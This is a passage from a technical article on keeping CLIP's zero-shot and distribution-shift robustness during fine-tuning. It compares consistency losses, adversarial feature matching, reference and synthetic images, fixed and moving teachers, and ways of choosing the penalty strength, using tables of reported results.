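- agreement between the clean image and its copy, (1/N) Σᵢ KL(f(xᵢ) ‖ f(x̃ᵢ)), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

People call both the matching term and the agreement term a consistency loss. The matching term compares the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one on the same altered image, so it preserves whatever the pretrained model did with that image, including its mistakes. The agreement term compares the fine-tuned model's outputs on two versions of an image. It doesn't use the pretrained model, so a model that gave the same answer to every image would satisfy it perfectly.

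The two terms can also conflict. Suppose the pretrained model assigns a 90% probability of "dog" to a clean photograph of a dog and only 60% to its altered copy. If the fine-tuned model reproduces both numbers, the matching term is zero, but the agreement term is positive because the two predictions differ. If it predicts 90% for both versions, the agreement term is zero and the matching term is positive. The agreement term therefore lets the fine-tuned model improve on the pretrained model for altered images that the pretrained model classifies less reliably.

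Yuan and colleagues tested the terms on CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column is the average over four shifted test sets.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63.3 | 49.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.2 | 45.4 |
| With the agreement term | 78.6 | 48.5 |
| With both terms | 78.8 | 52.2 |

The agreement term alone recovers about 70% of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning loses under distribution shift, which still leaves it below the pretrained model. Matching the pretrained model on altered images alone restores accuracy to roughly the pretrained level, and using both terms raises it above that level. The agreement term also raises ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points, which suggests that some of its benefit comes from training on more varied images, as usual. The ablation varies only the terms, so it can't show how much of the matching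 term's success depends on altering the images.

The average of 52.2% also combines gains and losses. With both terms, accuracy was higher than the pretrained model's on ImageNet-V2 (67.6% against 56.0%) and on sketches (45.9% against 42.3%). It was lower on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R (66.3% against 69.4%) and on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (28.9% against 31.6%). Rotating and recolouring a photograph does not make it look like a painting, so there was no reason to expect full protection on ImageNet-R.

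Altered copies seem especially useful when there are few originals. *Consistency-guided Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduces CoPrompt, which adapts CLIP from a handful of images per class. It penalises disagreement between the tuned and frozen models when each is given a differently perturbed version of the same input, so one term covers both kinds of consistency. Averaged over 11 datasets, its accuracy on classes absent from training was 2.09 points higher than that of MaPLe, another prompt-tuning method, and 1.13 points higher than that of PromptSRC. These were the only two earlier methods in the comparison that beat untuned CLIP on new classes. Adding Proxy-FDA, with its synthetic features, to PromptSRC gave a gain close to CoPrompt's 1.13 points. CoPrompt's harmonic mean of accuracy on old and new classes was only 0.51 points higher than PromptSRC's, about what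 the gain on new classes alone would produce.

### Images altered to mislead the model

Random edits rarely find the changes that a model handles worst. An *adversarial* image is one that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so as to cause the largest possible error. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, use such images in a feature penalty called FARE. For an image x, the loss is

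max ‖φ(z) − φ⁰(x)‖², over all images z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where φ is the encoder in training and φ⁰ the original one. The constraint means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, typically 2 or 4 steps on a scale of 255. There is no task loss and there are no labels, because the aim is an encoder that behaves like the original but resists attack.

The unaltered image is one of the candidates for z, so the loss is never smaller than the ordinary feature penalty ‖φ(x) − φ⁰(x)‖². If the loss were zero, the two encoders would be identical on clean images, and the new encoder would be constant in a small region around each one. FARE therefore trains the new encoder both to match the teacher and to produce the same features for different versions of an image, using the version with the largest loss rather than a random one.

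Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most twice the distance the image's features move, divided by the length of the original or fine-tuned feature vector, whichever is longer. If the features move only a little, the image's zero-shot scores therefore stay nearly the same for every possible class name. The bound applies to each image separately, so it guarantees nothing useful for an image whose features have moved a lot.

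They trained CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder on ImageNet images for two epochs, using about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. They then put it into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining anything else. LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering benchmarks fell from 76.2 with the original encoder to 71.1 with the one trained at ε = 2/255 and 65.0 with the one trained at ε = 4/255. Under attack at 2/255, the original encoder scored about 2, and the two trained encoders scored 33.2 and 36.2. TeCoA, an earlier method that trains the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet images correctly, lowered the clean scores further, to 61.6 and 55.2, so matching features was clearly the better way to keep the encoder usable inside another system.

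*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) trained a smaller encoder, CLIP ViT-B/32, with FARE at ε = 4/255 and found a much larger drop in performance on ordinary images with no attack.

| Test images | Pretrained CLIP | After FARE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 47.4 |
| Three shifted ImageNet sets, average | 55.6 | 38.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| Eight other datasets, average | 59.3 | 44.7 |
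| EuroSAT (one of the eight) | 45.3 | 14.8 |

Accuracy fell by 16 points on ImageNet itself, slightly more than the average drop on the eight other datasets, so the problem isn't just that the penalty fails to carry over from ImageNet to other images. The encoder failed to match the original even on the kind of image it was trained on, probably because a network of this size can't both reproduce the original features and keep them constant under small changes to every image. Its weights also ended up further from their pretrained values than after ordinary fine-tuning (43% of the original weights' norm, against 38%), although FARE's loss only compares the encoder's features with the original's.

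A smaller ε makes the demand easier to meet. Xing, Wang and colleagues trained the same size of encoder with FARE at ε = 1/255 in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). Average accuracy on clean images across 14 datasets fell only from 62.0% to 59.5%, while accuracy under attack rose from 2.4% to 22.1%. Their own method reached 38.4% under attack but only 55.8% on clean images, so someone who mainly wants to preserve the original features would still prefer FARE here.

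Xing and colleagues also compared different sets of images to attack. Their method, AdvFLYP, replaces ImageNet with a million image-caption pairs from the web and trains the encoder to match attacked images with their captions, using CLIP's own loss. Training the same way on ImageNet, with captions written by a language model, worked better than earlier methods but worse than training on web images. The variety of the web images therefore helped, in addition to the change of loss. Adding a penalty on feature movement raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left accuracy under the strongest attack almost unchanged, at 35.0%. A penalty on changes in image-text scores instead raised accuracy under attack to 37.4% and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

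Training on adversarial images does not have to cause the large losses in the table. *The Geometry of Robustness* proposes GRACE, which trains on these images with ImageNet labels but restricts the weights to small, structured changes. It also penalises the spread between an image's clean features, its features under attack and its features when the weights are perturbed. GRACE reached 74.2% on ImageNet and 25.4% under attack. Its average on the eight other datasets was 59.6%, within half a point of the pretrained model's.

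### Reference photographs

All these methods start from images in the training set, but the penalty can use others. *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents ZSCL, a method that uses public photographs as a substitute for CLIP's pretraining data. For each photograph, the original and current models convert its similarities to a list of texts into probabilities, and the penalty is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. A second term does the same for each text against a batch of images. The photographs don't need labels, and the texts don't have to describe them.

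They trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on 11 datasets in turn, from aircraft models to indoor and outdoor scenes, and reported two scores. "Transfer" is average zero-shot accuracy on the datasets the model has not yet been trained on, so it measures how much of the original ability survives. "Last" is average accuracy on all 11 datasets after the final round of training. The original model's Transfer score is 69.4. The table shows the scores for different choices of images, with ImageNet class names as the texts in every case.

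| Images for the penalty | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| Those of the current task | 56.7 | 80.2 |
| Flowers | 54.7 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.2 | 80.7 |
| Conceptual Captions (web images) | 57.2 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet, 1 class | 53.1 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 53.8 | 81.0 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 56.7 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 56.8 | 83.0 |

The variety of the images mattered more than their number. Training with the roughly 1,300 images of one ImageNet class gave a Transfer score of 53.1, while a similar number of images (1,000) drawn from all classes gave 56.3. Increasing the varied set from a thousand images to a million added another 2.4 points. The score did not rise steadily in between (57.8 with 10,000 images and 56.8 with 100,000), so differences of about a point may be noise.

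Varied reference images help because the penalty can only detect changes along directions in which those images differ. With a thousand pictures of one kind of dog, it can detect whether the features of that dog have moved, and perhaps those of fur and grass, but it can detect little change in those of vehicles. Still, the single class recovered 8.5 points, compared with 12.2 for all of ImageNet, so much of the protection extends beyond the kinds of images used in the penalty, as it does with LDIFS.

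The table also weakens the usual argument for reference images. Images of the current task preserved zero-shot accuracy as well as ImageNet images did, though using ImageNet raised the final accuracy on the 11 tasks by 2.8 points. Zheng and colleagues report that a penalty on the current task's images hinders learning. This makes sense because training needs to change the old model's outputs on those images, while its outputs on unrelated photographs can stay the same.

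The choice of texts had a larger effect than the choice of images. With ImageNet photographs in every case, the Transfer score was 51.8 when the texts were the current task's class names, 56.8 with ImageNet's class names, and 58.9 with 13,000 captions from the web. A thousand random sentences from CLIP's vocabulary gave 58.7, which is consistent with Lipsum-FT's success with nonsense strings.

A plain penalty on feature distance reached only 47.6 on Transfer, which seems to contradict the good results of LDIFS. But these experiments also train the text encoder. Small shifts of the image and text features in different directions can then worsen the match between them, which a separate penalty on each encoder does not measure.

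Reference images did not give complete protection either. Matching on ImageNet photographs and web captions left Transfer at 58.9, more than ten points below the original model. Adding a weight penalty raised it to 67.6, and the full method, which also averages the weights during training, reached 68.1. Based on the linear calculation, the weight penalty may help because it also acts along directions in which none of the reference images vary.

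### Synthetic images

Zheng and colleagues name the need for a reference dataset as their method's limitation and suggest generating one. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) generate theirs with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, in *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models*. Before each task, their method, GIFT, draws class names at random from ImageNet and the tasks already learned. It generates a thousand images from prompts such as "a photo of a dog" and discards them after training. The penalty compares the table of similarities between these images and their prompts in the model before the task with the same table in the model being trained. A second term rewards matching each image with its own prompt. A penalty on weight changes, adjusted during training, is strongest for the parameters that most affect the comparison.

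On the same 11 tasks, GIFT scored 69.3 on Transfer and 86.0 on Last, against 68.1 and 83.6 for ZSCL with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Wu and colleagues take this as a demonstration of how effective synthetic data are. Their own ablation points to the rest of the method instead. Without the adjustable weight penalty, and with a thousand inputs per task in each case, the results were:

| Images for the penalty | Transfer | Last |
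|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 69.0 | 84.0 |
| Synthetic, ImageNet classes only | 68.3 | 83.7 |
| Synthetic, ImageNet and earlier tasks' classes | 68.9 | 85.0 |

A thousand real photographs also worked better than ZSCL's hundred thousand. Adding synthetic images beyond the first thousand helped little. With the same ImageNet classes, real images did slightly better than synthetic ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute to noise in the generated images. A generator's advantage is that it can supply approximate images from earlier tasks whose data are no longer available. For someone who fine-tunes only once on a single task, ordinary photographs would work at least as well.

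GIFT's Transfer score is almost equal to the original model's, but this average doesn't show the gaps in what the reference classes cover. Zero-shot accuracy on each dataset, measured before the model was trained on it, was 7.0 points below the original's on car models, 5.5 points below on EuroSAT, and 10.5 points above on handwritten digits. ImageNet's class names include few satellite views and don't distinguish between makes of car. The obvious remedy would be to add class names for the domains that matter.

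### Costs and warning signs

| Inputs | Extra data | Extra computation | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning images | None | A pass through the frozen teacher | Features drift on unrelated images while the penalty stays low |
| Altered copies | None | A second pass through the model in training, plus the teacher | Accuracy holds under mild shifts but falls on paintings or unusual photographs |
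| Adversarial images | Unlabelled images; the task's own can serve | About ten extra forward and backward passes per step for a ten-step attack | Clean accuracy falls on the same kind of images as the penalty uses |
| Reference photographs | A thousand or more varied, unlabelled images | An extra batch through both models | Datasets unlike the reference set lose accuracy while the average holds |
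| Synthetic images | A generator and a list of class names | Generating the images, then the same extra batch | New tasks become harder to learn as the model fits the generator's images |

The final sign appeared when Wu and colleagues quadrupled the usual weight of the term that matches synthetic images to their prompts. The Last score fell from 85.0 to 82.4, while Transfer hardly changed.

If the images stay the same throughout training, the teacher needs to process each one only once, and its outputs can be saved to disk. Final predictions or features take little space. LDIFS's 192,000 numbers per image take about 0.77 megabytes at 32-bit precision, or nearly a terabyte for all of ImageNet, so running the teacher again at each step may be more practical. If the images are randomly edited during training, the teacher has to process every new copy, so saving its outputs doesn't help.

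## Choosing the teacher and the strength of the penalty

Most of the penalties so far compare the model with the untouched pretrained network. This *fixed teacher* has the abilities that the penalty should protect, but its features rarely suit the new task perfectly, so the penalty discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. A *moving teacher*, usually an average of the model's own weights during training, changes as the model learns and lets it move further from the pretrained network. The teacher and the penalty strength λ both affect how far the model moves, so it is hard to judge one without the other.

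### Why a fixed teacher stops the model short

In the linear model from the comparison of weight and feature penalties, training with a fixed teacher produces a mixture of the pretrained encoder and the best task solution. Along every direction that the fine-tuning images contain, the pretrained encoder's share is λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the model stops halfway between the two, and with λ = 0.1 it covers 91% of the distance to the task solution. More training does not bring it closer, because the mixture already minimizes the total loss. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues call the remaining distance "anchor bias".

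Lowering λ reduces this bias but also reduces the protection, because both depend on the same fraction. At λ = 1, the model falls short of the task solution by 50% of the distance from the pretrained map to that solution, and it keeps 50% of the pretrained map. At λ = 0.1, both figures are 9%. Directions that the images do not contain keep their pretrained map at any λ, so lowering λ reduces protection only along directions that the task uses.

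The bias reduces accuracy only when the task requires the features to change, because otherwise a trainable head can fit the task without changing them.

### Averaging the model's recent weights

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) presents CaRot, a method that uses a moving teacher and is meant to improve calibration as well as accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet raised this error from 0.074 to 0.219 on five shifted test sets.

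Like FLYP, CaRot trains both encoders with CLIP's image-text loss. It adds a term that keeps the image encoder's final projection matrix close to orthogonal, so the features do not collapse onto a few directions. It also adds a consistency loss, which compares the probabilities that the model and its teacher derive from image-text similarities. The penalty in Zheng and colleagues' ZSCL makes the same comparison, but CaRot uses the images and texts of the training batch.

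The teacher's probabilities give some weight to wrong but similar classes, which discourages overconfidence. Label smoothing also discourages it, but takes the same amount of probability from the correct class on every image. Used instead of the teacher, label smoothing raised average accuracy on the five shifted sets only from 59.51% to 59.60%, while the teacher raised it to 62.55%. The teacher's predictions for each image therefore help beyond softening the labels.

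CaRot's teacher is an *exponential moving average* (EMA) of the model's weights. It starts as a copy of the pretrained model. If ψ denotes the teacher's weights and θ the model's, each update is

ψ ← αψ + (1 − α)θ,

where α is the *momentum*. A model state that entered the average k updates ago has weight (1 − α)αᵏ, and after t updates the pretrained weights have weight αᵗ. The most recent states always dominate. As training converges, successive states become almost identical, so the teacher approaches the model and the gradient of the consistency loss approaches zero. Near the end of a long run, only the task loss still affects the model.

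How soon this happens depends on the update schedule. Oh and colleagues train for about 25,000 steps but update the teacher only every 500 steps, with a final momentum of 0.9. After those 50 updates, the pretrained weights make up at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the teacher. The average model state in the teacher is about nine updates old, or 4,500 training steps. If the teacher changed at every step with the same momentum, the average state would be only nine steps old. When Asadollahzadeh and colleagues tried this, the difference between the teacher's and the model's predictions almost disappeared early in training, whereas it shrank steadily with the usual schedule.

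### Averaging the whole run

TRACER, which Asadollahzadeh and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, replaces the exponential average with one over the entire training path. They call it a weighted moving average (WMA). Suppose a run has T updates. Update k gets a position in time between 0 and 1,

τₖ = (k + 0.5)/(T + 1),

and a weight that depends on that position,

κ(τ) = 1/√(τ(1 − τ)),

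leaving out a constant factor. This function is U-shaped, so the first and last states count most. At update t the teacher changes as follows:

ωₜ = κ(τₜ)/(κ(τ₀) + … + κ(τₜ)),

new teacher = (1 − ωₜ) × old teacher + ωₜ × current model.

The rule needs no stored copies of earlier models, only the teacher's weights and the running sum.

An example run with nine updates shows the difference between the two averages. The pretrained model is at 0 on a number line, the best task solution is at 1, and λ = 1. If the model settles completely between updates, as in the linear theory, it ends up halfway between the current teacher and 1. The exponential average has α = 0.5.

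For the first WMA update, κ(0.05) = 4.59 and κ(0.15) = 2.80, so ω₁ = 2.80/(4.59 + 2.80) = 0.38. The model is at 0.50, so the teacher moves from 0 to 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.19. The model then moves to about 0.60, halfway between 0.19 and 1.

| Update | Model, fixed teacher | EMA teacher | Model, EMA | WMA share ωₜ | WMA teacher | Model, WMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
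| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

After nine updates the model is 0.03 ahead of the EMA teacher but 0.20 ahead of the WMA teacher, so the WMA penalty still pulls it back. The pretrained weights make up 17% of the WMA teacher and 0.2% of the EMA teacher. A slower exponential average would also have stayed well behind the model. With α = 0.9, the teacher ends at 0.37 and the model at 0.67, closer to the start than with the WMA. The penalty from an exponential average weakens when the run is long compared with the period it averages over, so its momentum has to suit the length of the run.

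The WMA teacher also restrains the model only temporarily. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that, if training continues forever, the model converges to the best task solution along the directions in the data, and they present this as an advantage over the fixed teacher. Along the remaining directions, the model keeps its pretrained map. Plain fine-tuning reaches the same solution, so in the linear model a moving teacher that removes all the bias also removes all the protection the penalty added. The proof also applies to an exponential average, which converges sooner. If the model settled completely after each of 25,000 updates, even the WMA run in the example would end at about 0.97.

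Any lasting benefit must therefore come from stopping before convergence. A second theorem covers finite runs. If the weights move steadily in one direction, the final distance between model and teacher is at least the total distance moved multiplied by the pretrained weights' share of the teacher. This guarantee is weak because TRACER normally updates its teacher at every step, which reduces the pretrained weights' share to only about 0.3% after 25,000 steps. The guarantee is about as weak for CaRot's 50 updates.

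A better reason to expect a difference is that TRACER's teacher gives more weight to the states just after the start. The first 500 steps, while the learning rate is still rising from zero, make up about 9% of the final average in TRACER's teacher and less than 1% in CaRot's. If the model's parameters moved in a straight line at constant speed, TRACER's teacher would finish behind the model by half the total distance, and CaRot's by 18%. Real training slows down towards the end, which narrows both gaps. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues found that the divergence between the teacher's and the model's predictions on ImageNet stayed higher and steadier throughout training with the WMA.

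### The teachers on ImageNet

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with each kind of teacher, three times per method. The last column is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Method | Teacher | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, zero-shot | | 68.33 | 59.46 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 82.83 | 57.08 |
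| L2-SP | None (weight penalty) | 82.87 | 57.34 |
| Distillation | Fixed | 82.07 | 59.55 |
| FLYP | None | 82.72 | 60.61 |
| CaRot | EMA | 83.16 | 64.03 |
| TRACER | WMA | 82.76 | 65.46 |

The fixed teacher brings accuracy under shift back to the pretrained level but loses 0.8 points on ImageNet. TRACER scores 5.9 points higher than the fixed teacher under shift, and 12.4 points higher on ImageNet-A alone. The two methods differ in more than the teacher, although Asadollahzadeh and colleagues say that this comparison isolates the teacher's contribution. TRACER trains with CLIP's image-text loss and four losses that match the model to its teacher. One compares features directly, one compares similarity distributions as CaRot does, and two compare the model's images with the teacher's texts and the model's texts with the teacher's images. FLYP, which uses the image-text loss without a teacher,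 beats the fixed-teacher run by a point.

Oh and colleagues' ablation shows more clearly how much a moving teacher contributes. Their ordinary fine-tuning averaged 57.50% over five shifted sets (the same four and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions). Switching to the image-text loss raised the average to 59.40%. Adding the EMA teacher then raised it to 62.28%, and adding the orthogonality term brought it to 62.55%. The teacher therefore accounts for more than half of CaRot's gain. Adding only the teacher to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy under shift by 3.2 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.7.

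The fixed teacher in the table also raised accuracy under shift, by 2.5 points, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points. The two experiments differ in baselines, test sets and penalty strengths, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that the advantage of a moving teacher is smaller than 5.9 points and that part of it is better accuracy on the task itself, as the theory of anchor bias predicts.

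Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also varied how often TRACER's teacher is updated. Updating it at every step instead of once per epoch lets it follow the model more closely and move further from the pretrained one. Here, too, this mainly helped the fine-tuning task. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.38% to 82.76%, while accuracy over the five shifted sets hardly changed (63.98% against 64.07%).

The two moving teachers are easier to compare when both models are equally accurate on ImageNet. CaRot reaches 83.15% there and 62.54% on the five shifted sets, while TRACER with λ lowered to 0.5 reaches 83.16% and 63.70%. A version of TRACER that weights all past states equally reaches 83.09% and 63.22%. TRACER therefore seems to gain a little more than a point over CaRot on the shifted sets, with about half a point coming from its U-shaped weighting.

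Results with other encoders are mixed. On the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, TRACER beats CaRot by 1.2 points under shift but scores 0.7 points lower on ImageNet. On CLIP ResNet-50, the choice of teacher makes almost no difference under shift, where the two methods score 42.73% and 42.71%, barely above the pretrained model's 42.52%.

On an H100 GPU, one epoch of ImageNet took about 16 minutes with ordinary fine-tuning, 22 with TRACER and 29 with CaRot. Both TRACER and CaRot run a second network on every batch, which accounts for some of the extra time. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues attribute CaRot's further slowdown to its orthogonality term, but that seems unlikely because the term only multiplies one small matrix by its own transpose at each step. Differences between the implementations are a more plausible cause.

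### Finding λ

In the table, L2-SP gives almost the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. Yet in the benchmark of Mukhoti and colleagues, it prevented most of the forgetting, though it clearly reduced task accuracy. The most likely explanation is that one penalty was much weaker than the other. When each method is tested at only one λ, differences in penalty strength can easily be mistaken for differences between methods.

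The penalty strength λ does not carry over from one method to another. LDIFS uses λ = 10, CaRot 1.5 and TRACER 0.9, but LDIFS measures distances between feature vectors of fixed length, while CaRot measures divergences between probabilities. Even within one method, the right λ can change with the learning rate, the length of training and the task loss.

Mukhoti and colleagues chose the strength of LDIFS by validation on the fine-tuning task. This protects task accuracy but does not measure forgetting. If several strengths give nearly the same task accuracy, the choice between them depends on small random differences, even though the strengths may differ a lot in what they preserve. If the penalty reduces accuracy even slightly, validation favours the weakest penalty. LDIFS still did well, perhaps because a fairly strong feature penalty reduced accuracy so little on most of the ten tasks.

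TRACER's sweep over λ shows the downside such a choice can have. Accuracy under shift is the average over five test sets, and the last column is the calibration error on the same sets.

| λ | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Calibration error under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.25 | 61.86 | 0.136 |
| 0.2 | 83.29 | 62.67 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 83.16 | 63.70 | 0.087 |
| 0.7 | 82.90 | 64.02 | 0.079 |
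| 1.0 | 82.70 | 64.10 | 0.072 |
| 1.5 | 82.27 | 64.12 | 0.068 |
| 2.0 | 81.94 | 64.01 | 0.068 |
| 5.0 | 81.08 | 63.60 | 0.067 |
| 10.0 | 80.52 | 63.27 | 0.069 |

ImageNet accuracy is highest at λ = 0.2. Raising λ to 0.5 lowers it by 0.13 points and raises accuracy under shift by about a point. From 0.5 to 0.7, the loss on ImageNet and the gain under shift are about equal, at 0.26 and 0.32 points. From 0.7 to 1.5, ImageNet accuracy falls by another 0.63 points, while accuracy under shift rises by 0.10, which is within the variation between runs. Above 1.5, both accuracies fall. A reasonable choice is therefore between 0.5 and 0.7, or somewhat higher if calibration matters more than accuracy.

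In CaRot's sweep, a moderate penalty improves accuracy both on ImageNet and under shift. Without the teacher, the model scores 82.51% on ImageNet and 59.51% under shift. At λ = 1 it scores 83.23% and 62.21%, and at λ = 1.5 it scores 83.13% and 62.55%. Oh and colleagues chose λ = 1.5 using the smallest singular value of the feature covariance on ImageNet images. This value is small when the features hardly vary in some direction. They didn't use the shifted test sets to choose λ, so those sets remain a fair test. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy alone would have given λ = 1, which scores only 0.34 points lower under shift.

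When forgetting on other tasks is the concern, the same kind of sweep works with ΔLP, the change in probe accuracy, as the measure of retention:

1. Set aside validation images from the fine-tuning task and choose several unrelated datasets for measuring ΔLP. Keep a few more datasets for the final report, because choosing λ on a dataset makes the result there look slightly better than it is.
2. Train once without a penalty and once with the encoder frozen. The first run gives the amount of forgetting to prevent, and the second gives the task accuracy available with no forgetting at all.
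3. Train with strengths spaced by factors of about ten, for example from 0.01 to 100, then add two or three values where the results change fastest.
4. Plot task accuracy on the horizontal axis and average ΔLP on the vertical axis, with one point per λ. Discard every point that another point beats on both axes.
5. Decide how much task accuracy is worth giving up, and among the points within that limit, find the highest ΔLP. If several points are too close to tell apart, take the one with the best task accuracy.

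Where the plotted curve rises almost vertically, a stronger penalty prevents forgetting without lowering task accuracy, so λ is still too low. Where it runs almost horizontally to the left, increasing λ lowers task accuracy without preserving anything more. If ΔLP is still clearly negative in that flat part, a larger λ won't help, and the penalty probably needs different inputs or more layers. If task accuracy stays well below that of the run without a penalty, even at small λ, the teacher's features may be unsuitable for the task, and a moving teacher is worth trying.

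When task accuracy is already high, it helps to set the limit in terms of errors, because even a small drop from 98.5% to 98.0% means a third more errors. Checking the dataset with the lowest ΔLP also helps, because the average can be good even when one dataset has a large loss, as happened after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 with LDIFS.

Each point requires a complete training run. At 22 minutes per epoch and ten epochs per run, the 14 strengths that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues tested take about 51 hours on one processor. Shorter runs on a subset of the data can narrow the range first. They are less reliable for a moving teacher, because its distance from the model depends on the length of training. The last few candidates therefore need full-length runs.

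### Several tasks in succession

Someone who fine-tunes the same model on one task after another has to choose a teacher again for each task. The latest model has learned the earlier tasks, which the original was never fine-tuned on, but it may already have lost some of the original's pretrained abilities.

The table gives results from the linear model for a feature penalty with λ = 1 and a direction that appears in the images of three successive tasks. It shows how much the pretrained encoder and each task's own best solution contribute to the final encoder along that direction. The last row uses both teachers, with a penalty of strength 0.5 for each.

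| Teacher | Pretrained | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Latest model | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Both | 34% | 3% | 12.5% | 50% |

With the original model as teacher, half of the pretrained map remains no matter how many tasks follow, but each new task erases what the encoder learned from earlier tasks along shared directions. With the latest model as teacher, the encoder retains something from every task, but the pretrained share halves each time. Compared with using the latest model alone, using both slows the loss of the pretrained map, but the encoder retains less from earlier tasks and there is an extra network to run. With either teacher, a feature penalty on later tasks' images leaves the encoder unchanged along directions that only the first task used.

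L2-SP, a weight penalty, instead returns every weight that the current task does not use to its reference value. If the reference is the original model, training on a second task therefore erases what the model learned from the first, even where the two tasks have nothing in common. When a model is trained on a sequence of tasks, the reference should be the latest model unless the earlier tasks no longer matter.

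Zheng and colleagues' ZSCL uses the original CLIP as the teacher, while Wu and colleagues' GIFT uses the latest model, meaning the one from just before the current task. The original is the better teacher if the main goal is to keep CLIP's general abilities and a separate copy of the model can be stored for each finished task. If a single model has to perform all the tasks, the latest model has to be a teacher, alone or together with the original. The same choice applies to a moving average, because restarting the average at each task makes it start from the latest model.

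Forgetting is also more complicated to measure when a model is fine-tuned on several datasets in sequence. Mukhoti and colleagues extend ΔLP to this case by comparing the final model's probe accuracy on a dataset with the highest accuracy of any earlier model in the sequence, including the pretrained one. By this measure, a model can have forgotten some of what it learned about a dataset even though it still performs far better on it than the pretrained model did.

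The LDIFS paper fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on three sequences of three tasks. One sequence was house numbers (SVHN), then everyday objects (CIFAR-10), then aerial scenes (RESISC45). Final accuracy on house numbers was 96.68% with LDIFS, 90.29% with ordinary fine-tuning and 90.48% with Li and Hoiem's Learning without Forgetting. Fine-tuning on house numbers alone had given about 97% with or without the LDIFS penalty, so LDIFS kept nearly all of its accuracy on the first task. The other two methods made almost three times as many errors on house numbers.

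Learning without Forgetting did barely better than no protection, probably because the digit probabilities a model assigns to a photograph of a frog or a harbour are a poor measure of whether it can still read digits. LDIFS also constrains the early layers, which all three tasks share.

After training on two more tasks, even ordinary fine-tuning kept more than three quarters of its gain on house numbers over the pretrained encoder's 65.47%, so this is a mild test. The other two sequences only replace CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 or cars, so house numbers always come first and aerial scenes last. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about other orders, although order mattered in the ten-dataset benchmark.

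Three tasks are also too few to show how losses build up. Along a direction that every task uses, the linear model with the latest model as teacher and λ = 10 keeps 75% of the pretrained map after three tasks, but only 35% after eleven. Zheng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used eleven-task sequences, which are a harder test. On these sequences, ZSCL needed a weight penalty as well as output matching to stay close to the original model's zero-shot accuracy.

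Replaying stored examples addresses the problem more directly, because the old images and labels show when the model gets an old task wrong, whereas a penalty on new images can detect only changes that appear on those images. Lanzillotta and colleagues found in 2025 that even a small store may be enough for the encoder, though not for the head. When the old data are no longer available, generated images can partly replace them, as in GIFT.

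Replay can't protect abilities for which nobody has stored examples, which for a model like CLIP is most of them. It therefore combines well with the feature penalty. The penalty can use stored images as extra inputs, with the latest model as teacher, and can also compare the model with the original CLIP on a varied set of photographs. Someone with room for only a few hundred old images per task would probably gain more from using them this way than from raising λ on the new images alone.

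## Testing whether robustness to distribution shift survives

A fine-tuned encoder can remain useful for other tasks while the classifier built on it gets worse at recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Most papers on robust fine-tuning test for this decline by fine-tuning a model on ImageNet's photographs and then, without further training, measuring its accuracy on other images of the same classes.

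Four test sets are standard: ImageNet-V2 (new photographs much like the originals), ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions of 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of all 1,000) and ImageNet-A (photographs that are hard for classifiers). Some papers add ObjectNet to the average and others report ImageNet-A separately, so two papers' figures for "accuracy under shift" may not measure the same thing.

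### The same classes in different pictures

Unlike probe change (ΔLP), this test covers only the classes of the fine-tuning task and uses the head produced by fine-tuning.

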